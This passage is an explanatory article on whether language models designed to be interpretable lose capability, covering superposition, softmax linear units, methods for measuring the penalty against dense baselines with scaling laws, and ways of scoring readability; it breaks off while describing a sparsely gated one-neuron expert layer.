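# The capability cost of language models built to be interpretable

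## Why a language model that can be read might be a weaker one

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Today's chatbots and coding agents are built on that operation. Billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, determine what the model predicts. Training adjusts them automatically, and nobody writes down what any of them is for, so an engineer can print out every weight and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

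Interpretability research tries to close that gap. Most of it is post hoc, meaning that researchers study a finished model with outside tools. A smaller body of work changes the model itself so that its parts have meanings a person can read. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such designs, defines a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable components lie on the path that produces the output, so that changing one of them changes what the model does.

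An interpretable language model might be weaker because constraints on how it organises its computation rule out some of the solutions that training could otherwise find, perhaps the best ones. The interpretability penalty is how much less capable an interpretable model is than an ordinary model given the same resources.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

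Each layer adds to the residual stream in two ways. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "it" can pick up something from a noun eight words earlier. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of neurons, then works on each position separately. A simple neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through an activation function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the product to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). After the last layer, one more table of weights converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores, called output logits,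 into probabilities.

Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next. If the model gave that token probability p, the loss is −ln p, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss is averaged over a large body of text, and lower is better. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied transformers of 10 million to 50 billion parameters, whose losses lay between about 3 and 1.6 nats. Those losses correspond to a typical probability of 5% to 20% for the right token. In most cases, a difference of 0.01 nats was equivalent to a difference of roughly 5% in model size. The paper compared its models with a dense baseline, which is an ordinary transformer trained without an interpretability constraint.

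### Neurons with several meanings

Anyone who wants to read a transformer will look at the neurons early on. The residual stream has no preferred axes. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason for the 300th number in the stream to mean anything by itself. In the MLP, the activation function breaks that symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately.

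Ideally, each neuron would stand for one feature, a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is Python code". Neurons that come close to this are called monosemantic. For example, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in a one-layer model that appears to fire on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The classic example, from an image model, responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws.

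The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can benefit a model.

Suppose a network must pass two features, x₁ and x₂, through a single number h and then recover both. Each feature is independently active with probability p, and its value is between 0 and 1 when active and zero otherwise. The network can store the features with opposite signs, h = x₁ − x₂, and read x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). If only x₁ is active, at 0.8, the readings are 0.8 and 0. If only x₂ is active, at 0.5, the readings are 0 and 0.5. Both results are correct. But if both features are active at those strengths, then h = 0.3 and the readings are 0.3 and 0, so each is off by 0.5, an error called interference.

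The alternative is to use h for x₁ alone and drop x₂. This gives an average squared error of p/3, since the network is wrong whenever x₂ is active. Sharing h gives an error of p²/3, since the network is wrong only when both features are active. When p is 1/100, sharing gives an error a hundred times smaller. When the features are always active, dropping x₂ is better, because a network that always outputs x₂'s average has an error of 1/12, against 1/3 for sharing. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also switch abruptly between dropping and sharing as p changes.

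Networks can also compute with shared neurons. In another experiment, 40 neurons had to produce the absolute values of 100 features. Without sharing, each feature takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would serve only 20 features. When features were frequently active, each neuron was used for only one feature. Once the features were rare enough, the network represented more of them than it had neurons. The experiment does not measure how much a network gains from superposition, because making features rarer changes the task, so the networks' losses can't be compared.

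### From superposition to a penalty

The argument that readable models must be weaker has four steps:

1. Text has more useful features than a layer has neurons.
2. Ordinary training uses superposition to fit the surplus in.
3. A readable design, with one meaning per neuron, rules superposition out.
4. The readable model therefore represents fewer features and predicts worse.

Text almost certainly has very many features, though nobody has counted them and the count depends on what one calls a feature. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models can recall modestly well-known people, including several of the researchers themselves, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

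Whether real language models pack in that surplus by superposition is much less settled. The dispute sharpened in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that the field had misread its founding examples. In this account, when a network has too few neurons, they represent broader concepts rather than several unrelated ones. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars in general where a larger network has several for particular cars. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. The essay presents its account as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations.

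Other results support this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to untangle activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

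The shared number h = x₁ − x₂ in the example above is a plain case of superposition, yet it would count as two clean poles with one job each, and it never signals both features at once. A neuron shared by three unrelated features would be harder to count as clean. Goodfire's own follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, acknowledges that some neurons are polysemantic. Its main measurement is of sparsity. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in one model raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same loss budget to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token, but a greater number. Even if each neuron is clean, that leaves many to read for each token, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the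 largest.

The dispute affects how much capability a model would lose by being made interpretable. If ordinary neurons are nearly monosemantic already, a design that forces them to be so would reduce capability only slightly and make the model only slightly easier to interpret. Small models with coarser neurons would still lose some capability, because a network that cannot distinguish one kind of car from another will predict worse where the difference matters.

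A design can rule out superposition in one part of a model and leave it in another. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, note that even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through a residual stream with too few dimensions for them, so the connections between features would overlap. Elhage and colleagues found a related problem with their softmax linear unit, an activation function that pushes features onto single neurons. By itself, it made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, as the argument predicts. An extra normalisation step recovered the lost performance, but they came to suspect that it did so partly by letting superposition back in through small activations, which may have made the models less readable.

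An interpretable design doesn't have to remove all superposition. Training settles at the amount where slightly more or less makes almost no difference to the loss, so Elhage and colleagues expect that a design could remove some superposition with little effect on performance. Trying to remove all of it would hurt performance more.

The last step, from fewer features to worse predictions, holds when the number of neurons is fixed. In practice, model builders are limited by compute rather than neurons. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the difference with mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks, called experts, and run only a few blocks on each token, so that neurons for German can stay idle on French text. Such a model can have several times as many neurons for a similar amount of computation. If only the neurons that fire required computation, a network could split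 each polysemantic neuron into dedicated ones without using more compute, and superposition would probably stop being worthwhile. Real hardware is far from that ideal. Even so, a design can have a large interpretability penalty at equal neuron count and a small one at equal compute.

### The case that readable models lose nothing

Older research disputes that there is any general trade-off. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, especially for structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables whose columns are things like age or income. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes is equally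 accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable models helped the team find errors in the data and improve accuracy by more than that. INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, recounts how Rudin's group disproved the assumption, made by the organisers of a public competition, that only black boxes could predict loan defaults well.

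The explanation is called the Rashomon effect. Many datasets can be fit by a large set of different models that are about equally accurate, and a large set is likely to include some simple ones. Noise enlarges the set. Rudin explains in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026) that when outcomes are partly random, the data cannot support a complicated model over a simple one.

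Evidence from tabular data lends little support to a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that many language model architectures might perform about equally well yet differ greatly in how easy they are to reverse-engineer. A table's columns already contain meaningful features, whereas a language model has to build its features from tokens, and no one can read how it does so. Text is noisy too, but larger language models keep reaching lower loss, so noise doesn't limit useful complexity in the way it does for tables. A person can understand the whole of a simple model of a table, but no model that small predicts text well. Rudin herself told AIhub that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", since nobody has settled what interpretability would mean for them.

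Her warning about comparisons does apply to language models. Removing parts from a complex model lowers its accuracy, which can create an apparent trade-off between readability and accuracy. A fair test requires tuning the readable design separately to get its best performance.

### What the designs make readable

Gao and colleagues sort interpretable language models by five design principles. White-box transformers, whose layers are derived from a stated mathematical objective, belong in the first row of the table, and activation functions that discourage mixed neurons belong in the last.

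| Design principle | What a person can read | Examples | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | The operations, as steps with a clear mathematical meaning | Additive models, white-box transformers | Less expressive, less efficient to train |
| Concept alignment | Internal variables that match human concepts | Concept bottleneck models | Lost information, or extra labelling |
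| Representational decomposability | Vectors split into separate channels | Backpack models, which add up fixed "sense vectors" for each word | Trouble with meanings that do not simply add |
| Explicit modularisation | Which module handles which input | Mixture-of-experts models with specialised experts | Routing complicates training |
| Latent sparsity induction | The few connections or neurons that matter for a behaviour | Weight-sparse transformers, sparse gates | Harder training, possibly less expressive |

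The rows overlap. Some concept models add a side channel for information the named concepts miss, which recovers accuracy but gives up part of the guarantee that the concepts explain the output. Gao and colleagues stress that the field has no accepted measure of interpretability. Researchers mostly report proxies such as sparsity, but a sparse model can still have many polysemantic neurons.

The survey concludes that interpretability and performance need not exclude each other. But researchers have tried most of these designs only at small or moderate scale, where even a dense baseline is a weak model.

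## How to measure the cost of an interpretable design

A readable model is easy to build if performance doesn't matter. As Elhage and colleagues note, one could replace any neural network with a linear regression. To find out what a serious design costs, researchers train it alongside a dense baseline, in six steps:

1. Choose the dense baseline.
2. Decide which resource both models get in equal amounts.
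3. Tune both models.
4. Compare their loss and their scores on downstream tasks, such as answering exam questions.
5. Convert the difference into a multiplier on model size or compute.
6. Measure readability on the same models.

Whichever resource the models share, a poor choice at any step can hide the interpretability penalty or inflate it.

### The baseline and the matching rule

The baseline should be as good as current practice allows and differ from the interpretable model only in lacking the interpretability constraint. Changes unrelated to readability can improve a model as much as the constraint worsens it. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) normalised the residual stream partway through an ordinary transformer and added an earlier block's output back in. Without that change, the transformer needed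 1.25 times as much compute to reach the same loss, at a budget of 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOPs). If an interpretable design included such an improvement and its baseline did not, a comparison at equal compute would hide a penalty of that size.

Researchers commonly compare models matched on parameters, training tokens, training compute or running time, and the choice can determine which model comes out ahead. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed that different measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. The Universal Transformer, which reuses one set of weights at every layer, did well for its number of parameters but badly for its FLOPs. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had the opposite result on both measures and also did well for its speed.

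Matching models by parameter count is convenient and shows whether they fit in the same memory. But it ignores how much computation each parameter is used for, so it overstates the penalty for a design whose parameters mostly go unused. It is especially misleading for small models with an added module. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes models from Guide Labs that pass their predictions through a library of concepts. The concept module holds about 89% of all parameters when the underlying transformer has 10 million, and about 4% when it has 8 billion. Matching on total parameters would compare the smallest transformer with a dense one about nine times its size.

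Comparing models trained on the same number of tokens is sensible when good text is the scarce resource, but it doesn't account for any extra computation that the interpretable design requires per token.

Comparing models at equal training compute suits most questions about capability, since compute is a large part of what developers pay for. The usual estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of training FLOPs, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. But FLOP counts can mislead when most of a model's weights are zero. The count may leave out every multiplication by zero, while current chips save little time by skipping zeros scattered through a matrix. The capability penalty would then look far smaller at equal FLOPs than at equal running time.

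Measuring running time on real hardware reveals this problem. But running time also depends on the chip, the software and the programmer's skill, so it favours dense models, because engineers have already optimised chips and software for them. Training is also only part of the total cost. Dehghani and colleagues cite estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that 80–90% of machine learning work consists of running finished models, so a design that trains cheaply could still be expensive to use.

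### Finding the best model for each budget

Two models trained with the same compute can differ in size and in how much text they train on. With 10²⁰ FLOPs, a model with 1 billion parameters can train on about 17 billion tokens, and one with 250 million parameters can train on about 67 billion. A model can be too small to represent enough, or too large to train on enough text with the compute available. If the best size for an interpretable design differs from its baseline's, testing both at the baseline's best size would inflate the penalty at equal compute.

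An IsoFLOP comparison avoids this. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues introduced the method in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each one, adjusting the number of tokens to keep total compute fixed. For each budget, plotting final loss against the logarithm of model size gives a U-shaped curve. A parabola fitted to the points locates the minimum, which is the lowest loss achievable at that budget. To compare two designs, a researcher runs this procedure for both and compares their minimum losses at the same budget.

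The valleys are not exact parabolas, which introduces a bias. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to published data from Meta's Llama 3 models. The resulting estimate of the best number of training tokens was about 60% higher than the estimate from a direct fit of the whole loss surface. At the compute budget of the largest Llama 3 model, using that estimate would waste 6.5% of the compute. An error of that size hardly matters for a design that needs 1.5 times the baseline's compute, but it could easily create or erase a penalty of a few percent.

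### Tuning and testing

Researchers must choose many training settings in advance, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examines how much these choices distort comparisons between optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made a baseline with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers doubled training speed, but against a well-tuned baseline, none was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

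A poorly tuned baseline would make an interpretable architecture look better than it is, and could hide a compute multiplier of 2. Copying the baseline's settings to the interpretable model makes that model look worse than it is. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found that their models needed higher learning rates as more of the weights became zero, so they searched for the best rate in every experiment. Using the baseline's learning rate would have made their sparsest models look worse than they were.

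The comparison should also use models that have finished training. The learning rate usually falls towards the end of a run, and Wen and colleagues saw the ranking of optimizers change as it fell.

Loss is the most precise way to compare the finished models, provided it is calculated the same way on the same text. Madsen and colleagues built concept versions of ordinary language models and of diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens. For the diffusion models they could only estimate an upper bound on the loss, so they compared each concept model with a baseline of its own type.

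The loss is an average over all text, so it can also hide a decline in a particular skill. Chen and colleagues cite research on looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. At equal computational depth, these models roughly matched ordinary transformers on reasoning tasks but did much worse on memorisation. If an interpretable design similarly damaged a model's memory for facts, the loss might rise only slightly, so the comparison should include downstream tests.

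### From a loss gap to a multiplier

Because loss falls very slowly with scale, a small gap in nats can correspond to a large difference in model size or compute. The gap can be expressed in model size, as Elhage and colleagues did for softmax linear units. A model that matches a baseline twice its size has a size multiplier of 2. The size multiplier alone doesn't determine the compute multiplier, because halving a model's size halves the training compute if the number of tokens stays the same, but quarters it if the tokens are halved too. A model that performs like a baseline half its size may therefore have used two or four times the baseline's training compute, depending on how many tokens the baseline saw.

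The conversion to compute needs a scaling law. Suppose that loss falls as compute to the power −0.06, the exponent that Madsen and colleagues fitted to their ordinary language models. Multiplying compute by m then multiplies the loss by m^(−0.06). If the interpretable model's loss is 1% too high, it needs enough extra compute that m^0.06 = 1.01, which gives

m = 1.01^(1/0.06) ≈ 1.18.

Making up for a 1% higher loss takes about 1.18 times the compute, a 2.5% higher loss takes about 1.5 times, and an 8% higher loss takes about 3.6 times.

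This rule assumes that enough compute could push the loss all the way to zero. It can't, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore wrote the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the irreducible loss and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. If the budget is always split in the best way, this becomes L = E + kC^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α + β). The second term is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. The original estimates give E = 1.69 and γ of about 0.15. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected an error in the fitting and got E = 1.82, with parameters that imply a γ of about 0.18.

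The exponents 0.06 and 0.15 are compatible because the first applies to the total loss and the second only to the reducible part. If the irreducible loss is 1.7 and the reducible loss is 1.0, the total is 2.7. When the reducible part falls with an exponent of 0.15, the total falls with an exponent of 0.15 × 1.0/2.7, or about 0.056. The simple rule works well near that total, but it underestimates the cost for much larger models, where less of the loss is reducible.

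### Three ways the penalty can change with scale

A penalty measured on small models is useful for predicting larger ones only if one knows how it changes. There are three simple possibilities.

With a **fixed compute multiplier**, the interpretable model always performs like a baseline trained with the same fraction of its compute, such as 1/1.55. The gap in nats then shrinks in proportion to the reducible loss. Many changes to ordinary language models behave roughly like this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reversed several improvements made to transformers since 2017. The older version needed more compute to reach the same loss, but as compute increased, its loss fell at almost the same rate as the newer version's.

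**A fixed gap in nats.** If the baseline's reducible loss is R and the gap is g, the interpretable model's reducible loss is R + g. A baseline could reach that higher loss with less compute, and the ratio between the two budgets is

compute multiplier = (1 + g/R)^(1/γ).

The multiplier grows as R falls. With illustrative values of 0.0675 nats for the gap (2.5% of a total loss of 2.7) and 0.15 for γ, the multiplier is 1.55 when R is 1.0 and 2.33 when R is 0.5. Halving R takes about 100 times as much compute (2^(1/0.15)). The simple rule with an exponent of 0.06 would give a multiplier of only 1.65 when R is 0.5. If the gap never closes, the interpretable model has a higher irreducible loss than the baseline. Once the baseline's loss falls below that level, no amount of compute would let the interpretable model match it.

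If a design changes the scaling exponent, its loss and the baseline's fall at different rates as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues found this when they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times to reach 2.5. An interpretable design could also have the better exponent, and then its penalty at equal compute would shrink and eventually become an advantage.

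The table follows three hypothetical designs that start with the same gap. Each cell gives the gap at equal compute, then the compute multiplier.

| Trend | Baseline's reducible loss: 1.0 | 0.5 (about 100 times the compute) | 0.25 (about 10,000 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute multiplier | 0.068 nats; 1.55 | 0.034 nats; 1.55 | 0.017 nats; 1.55 |
| Fixed gap in nats | 0.068 nats; 1.55 | 0.068 nats; 2.33 | 0.068 nats; 4.92 |
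| Exponent of 0.14 instead of 0.15 | 0.068 nats; 1.55 | 0.059 nats; 2.10 | 0.043 nats; 2.86 |

In the last row, the loss gap narrows while the multiplier nearly doubles. The design becomes less efficient relative to the baseline, although someone who tracked only the loss would conclude that it was catching up.

The second and third trends are hard to tell apart even after a hundredfold increase in compute, and most experiments on interpretable designs cover a narrow range of compute. Fitted curves are unreliable beyond that range. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of scaling experiments. For each set, they found curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit, then extended them to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Imperfect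 fitting explains some of this spread, but on synthetic data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

Those figures are for single curves, and two designs trained on the same text probably share some of the error, so the ratio between them should be less uncertain. But the irreducible loss, which matters most for detecting a fixed gap, is hard to estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues' correction changed it by 0.12 nats, nearly twice the gap in the example. The best test is to train a larger model and check whether its loss matches the curve's prediction. Chen and colleagues did this for one of their non-interpretable designs, at eight times the largest compute used in the fit, and the prediction held.

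### Measuring readability

The readability score has to come from the same trained model as the loss. When Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained their sparse models on more tokens, the loss improved but the circuits generally got larger, so pairing the loss from a long run with the circuits from a short one would report a combination that no trained model had achieved.

The most direct approach is to have people look at neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed raters the passages that activated a neuron most strongly. After a minute or two, the rater marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The raters didn't know which model a neuron came from, but their standards differed. One accepted about 20% of the baseline model's neurons, and the other two accepted about 40%. The researchers later grew more pessimistic about the method because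 it misses any extra meanings that a design shifts to a neuron's weaker activations.

Automated scores replace the human rater with a language model, which makes it practical to check many more parts. Madsen and colleagues took the tokens that each named concept promotes most and had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well they fit the concept's label. For example, a concept labelled "publishing" should promote words about publishing. The rating doesn't show whether the concept becomes active in the right passages, which they measured separately.

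Circuit size measures how much of the model a behaviour needs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, an algorithm removed as many parts of the model as it could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, and the researchers counted the remaining connections. The method also works on dense models, so they could compare sparse and dense models with the same overall loss. The result depends on which tasks are chosen and how well the algorithm removes unnecessary parts. The researchers also acknowledge that compactness doesn't fully capture what people mean by interpretability.

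For concept models, one can measure the share of the output that passes through concepts. In the Guide Labs models, the score for each possible next token is a sum of contributions from named concepts, from unnamed concepts the model learned by itself, and from a remainder. The measure ignores signs, so if these contributions are 3, 1 and −1, the concepts' share is 4/5, or 80%. Unnamed concepts count towards the share, so a high figure doesn't mean a person can name what drove the output. Removing the remainder would raise the share to 100% without making any concept clearer. Madsen and colleagues tried this but kept the remainder, because removing it reduced the model's capability too much.

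These measures can't be converted into one another. One counts readable neurons, another counts connections, and a dense baseline has no concept share. Two measures can even rank the same models in opposite orders. When Gao, Rajaram and colleagues set more weights to zero, the circuits became smaller, which suggests a more readable model. But it generally became harder to replace each activation with an on-or-off value, so explaining the model would also require accounting for how strong each activation is. Researchers would have to apply the same measure to two families of designs to show that one gives more readability than the other for the same compute.

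## Activation functions and gates that give each neuron one meaning

Designers can try to give each neuron one meaning by changing how neurons respond to their inputs, or by adding many more neurons and running only a few at a time. Anthropic's softmax linear unit (SoLU), from 2022, makes the neurons in a layer compete. Newer designs, including sgatlin, Monet and MoE-X, use a gate to choose which neurons or groups of neurons process each token.

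### Neurons that compete

Many transformers in 2022 used an activation function called the GeLU. It multiplies a neuron's input x by roughly sigmoid(1.7x), a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x. The sigmoid works like a volume control, and each neuron has its own. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a softmax, which ties the volume controls of the whole layer together:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

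Here x stands for the inputs to all the neurons in the layer. The softmax raises e to the power of each input and divides the results by their sum, which gives each neuron a share between 0 and 1. The shares add up to 1, so a neuron with a large input leaves little for the others. With four neurons, the effect looks like this:

| Inputs | Outputs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | about (4, 0, 0, 0) | A feature on one neuron survives |
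| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | A feature spread over four neurons shrinks |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | about (2, 0, 2, 0) | Strong neurons silence weak ones |

A feature therefore has more influence on the output if it has its own neuron, which creates pressure during training to give it one.

### The cost with and without LayerNorm

In preliminary experiments, models using SoLU by itself performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. The SoLU models therefore needed about 1.4 to 4 times as much compute as the smaller ordinary models they matched, depending on how much text the smaller models train on.

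Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU, which almost eliminated the loss in performance. A LayerNorm subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps their overall size constant. They trained models from 10 million to about 50 billion parameters, and each performed as well as a baseline model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. For the largest model, the ratio was 1.01. The researchers attributed these small differences to noise.

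This comparison is unusually well controlled because the SoLU models had the same hyperparameters and architecture as their baselines, apart from the activation function and its LayerNorm. They trained less than 1% more slowly and showed no visible performance penalty at equal parameter count, compute or running time. Nobody had tuned the training settings for SoLU, so the comparison may understate its performance. Most scores on seven downstream tests were similar, but SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts.

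### What the raters saw

To test whether the neurons had become more readable, the researchers ran the blinded rating exercise described earlier at five model sizes, with 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from its baseline. In the four smaller sizes, up to 40 layers, the raters found a plausible single rule for about 60% of SoLU neurons and about 35% of baseline neurons.

In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%. With 60 neurons on each side, that is about 25 against 20, a difference that chance could easily produce. Elhage and colleagues didn't know why the benefit had faded. Larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated for a rater to recognise in a minute or two, or something about very deep models may weaken SoLU's effect. SoLU helped least at the size closest to the models that people most want to understand.

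The extra LayerNorm may account for some of the gain on its own, because a 16-layer model with it but without SoLU scored about halfway between the baseline and the SoLU model.

Researchers had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layer of ordinary transformers, but in SoLU models they could quickly explain many neurons in the early layers. One of these neurons responded to the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none of them responded to it in English. A neuron in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they gave a count of people.

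Few developers adopted the design. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes SoLU transformers as uncommon and lists this as a limitation of a later method by Foote and colleagues, which works only on SoLU models. The method draws a graph of the token sequences that activate each neuron.

### What LayerNorm lets back in

SoLU discourages spread-out features by shrinking them, but the LayerNorm that follows scales small activations back up. For example, SoLU turns the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), which makes the concentrated pattern about seven times as strong as the spread-out one. The LayerNorm then turns these into about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which are equally strong. A spread-out feature therefore reaches the rest of the model at full strength as long as no concentrated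 feature is active at the same time.

The algebra makes the point more sharply. Dividing every activation in a layer by the same number has no effect on what comes out of a LayerNorm, and the softmax's denominator is such a number. Therefore

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × exp(x)).

A model could skip the softmax's division and produce the same output. The division changes only the activations between the SoLU and the LayerNorm, which are the ones the raters looked at.

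Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models had two tiers of features. Some were aligned with single neurons and dominated whenever they were active, while others were spread across neurons and had a large effect only when the LayerNorm amplified them. To check, they examined passages that activated a neuron weakly as well as strongly, before and after the LayerNorm. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. A researcher sorted about a thousand passages that activated it by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated passages were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it.

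That experiment was informal and covered one neuron, and the researcher knew which passages were which. But it fits the changes in performance, which fell when SoLU suppressed superposition and recovered when the LayerNorm let superposition return.

It also undermines the ratings, because the raters saw only strong activations, which SoLU is designed to clean up. A hidden second tier would not have changed their scores, which is why the researchers later lost confidence in the measure. The 60% figure is best read as the share of neurons with one recognisable main function. It does not show how much of the model's work those functions cover.

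### The objection that interpretability isn't free

Critics of SoLU concluded from this that, more generally, equal loss is a reason to be suspicious of a model whose neurons look simpler. They argue that training already pushes an ordinary model to get as much as it can from every neuron, so another model of the same size with the same loss presumably represents about as many features. If half its neurons look simple, the complexity must have moved elsewhere, perhaps somewhere harder to inspect.

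The worry grows when researchers choose among many designs, because they will keep the ones that look readable and match the baseline. A design with hidden complexity that the current tools miss passes both tests, so the search could favour such designs without anyone intending it.

The objection seems right for SoLU with a LayerNorm, but it is too strong as a general rule. It assumes that training always makes the best possible use of the neurons, so that a given loss implies a given amount of mixing. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found small networks for which this is false. Each network had to use 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features compressed into 64 numbers, with an average of eight features active at once. Changing only the learning rate produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons.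 At the highest learning rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were almost monosemantic.

In the readable networks, the neurons with a single meaning had negative biases, so each neuron stayed inactive until its input passed a threshold. This filtered out interference from other features. Starting all the neurons with negative biases quite reliably steered training towards the readable solution. In a harder task, where the network had to output absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss.

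Two networks of the same size can therefore perform equally well while one is much easier to interpret, with nothing extra hidden in it. There are limits to how far this applies to language models. Even the most monosemantic networks kept roughly 64 very polysemantic neurons, which together made a broad adjustment to the output. The networks also had twice as many neurons as features. The critics' argument is stronger for language models, where a layer almost certainly has fewer neurons than there are useful features of text. Adding neurons made Jermyn and colleagues' networks more monosemantic but took more compute, and their simple attempts to reduce that compute through sparsity raised the loss a lot.

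A year later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported a more discouraging result. The Anthropic team had trained models so sparse that only one neuron could fire at a time. This ruled out superposition, which needs several neurons to be active together, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The text contains four features, A, B, C and D, which are equally common and never occur together. The correct next token is different for each feature.

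- If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82 nats.
- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture couldn't produce a language model in which every neuron has a single meaning, and turned to studying trained models with sparse autoencoders.

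Their example depends on having one neuron for four features. With four neurons, only one of which fires at a time, each feature could have its own neuron and the loss would fall to zero. Mixing features lowers the loss because neurons are scarce, so the natural response is to reduce the computation each neuron needs, which gates can do.

### A gate that picks single neurons

An ordinary mixture-of-experts model has large experts, each with thousands of neurons. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to one neuron. The resulting layer, called sgatlin (for "sparsely gated linear neurons"), replaces the MLP in every layer of a transformer. In a model with about 4 billion parameters, it works as follows:

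1. A small gating network compresses the residual stream at the current token into 128 numbers.
2. It compares these numbers with two lists of 100 keys and gives each key a score. Every pair of keys, one from each list, belongs to one neuron, and the neuron's score is the sum of the two. This way, 200 scores are enough to rank 10,000 neurons.
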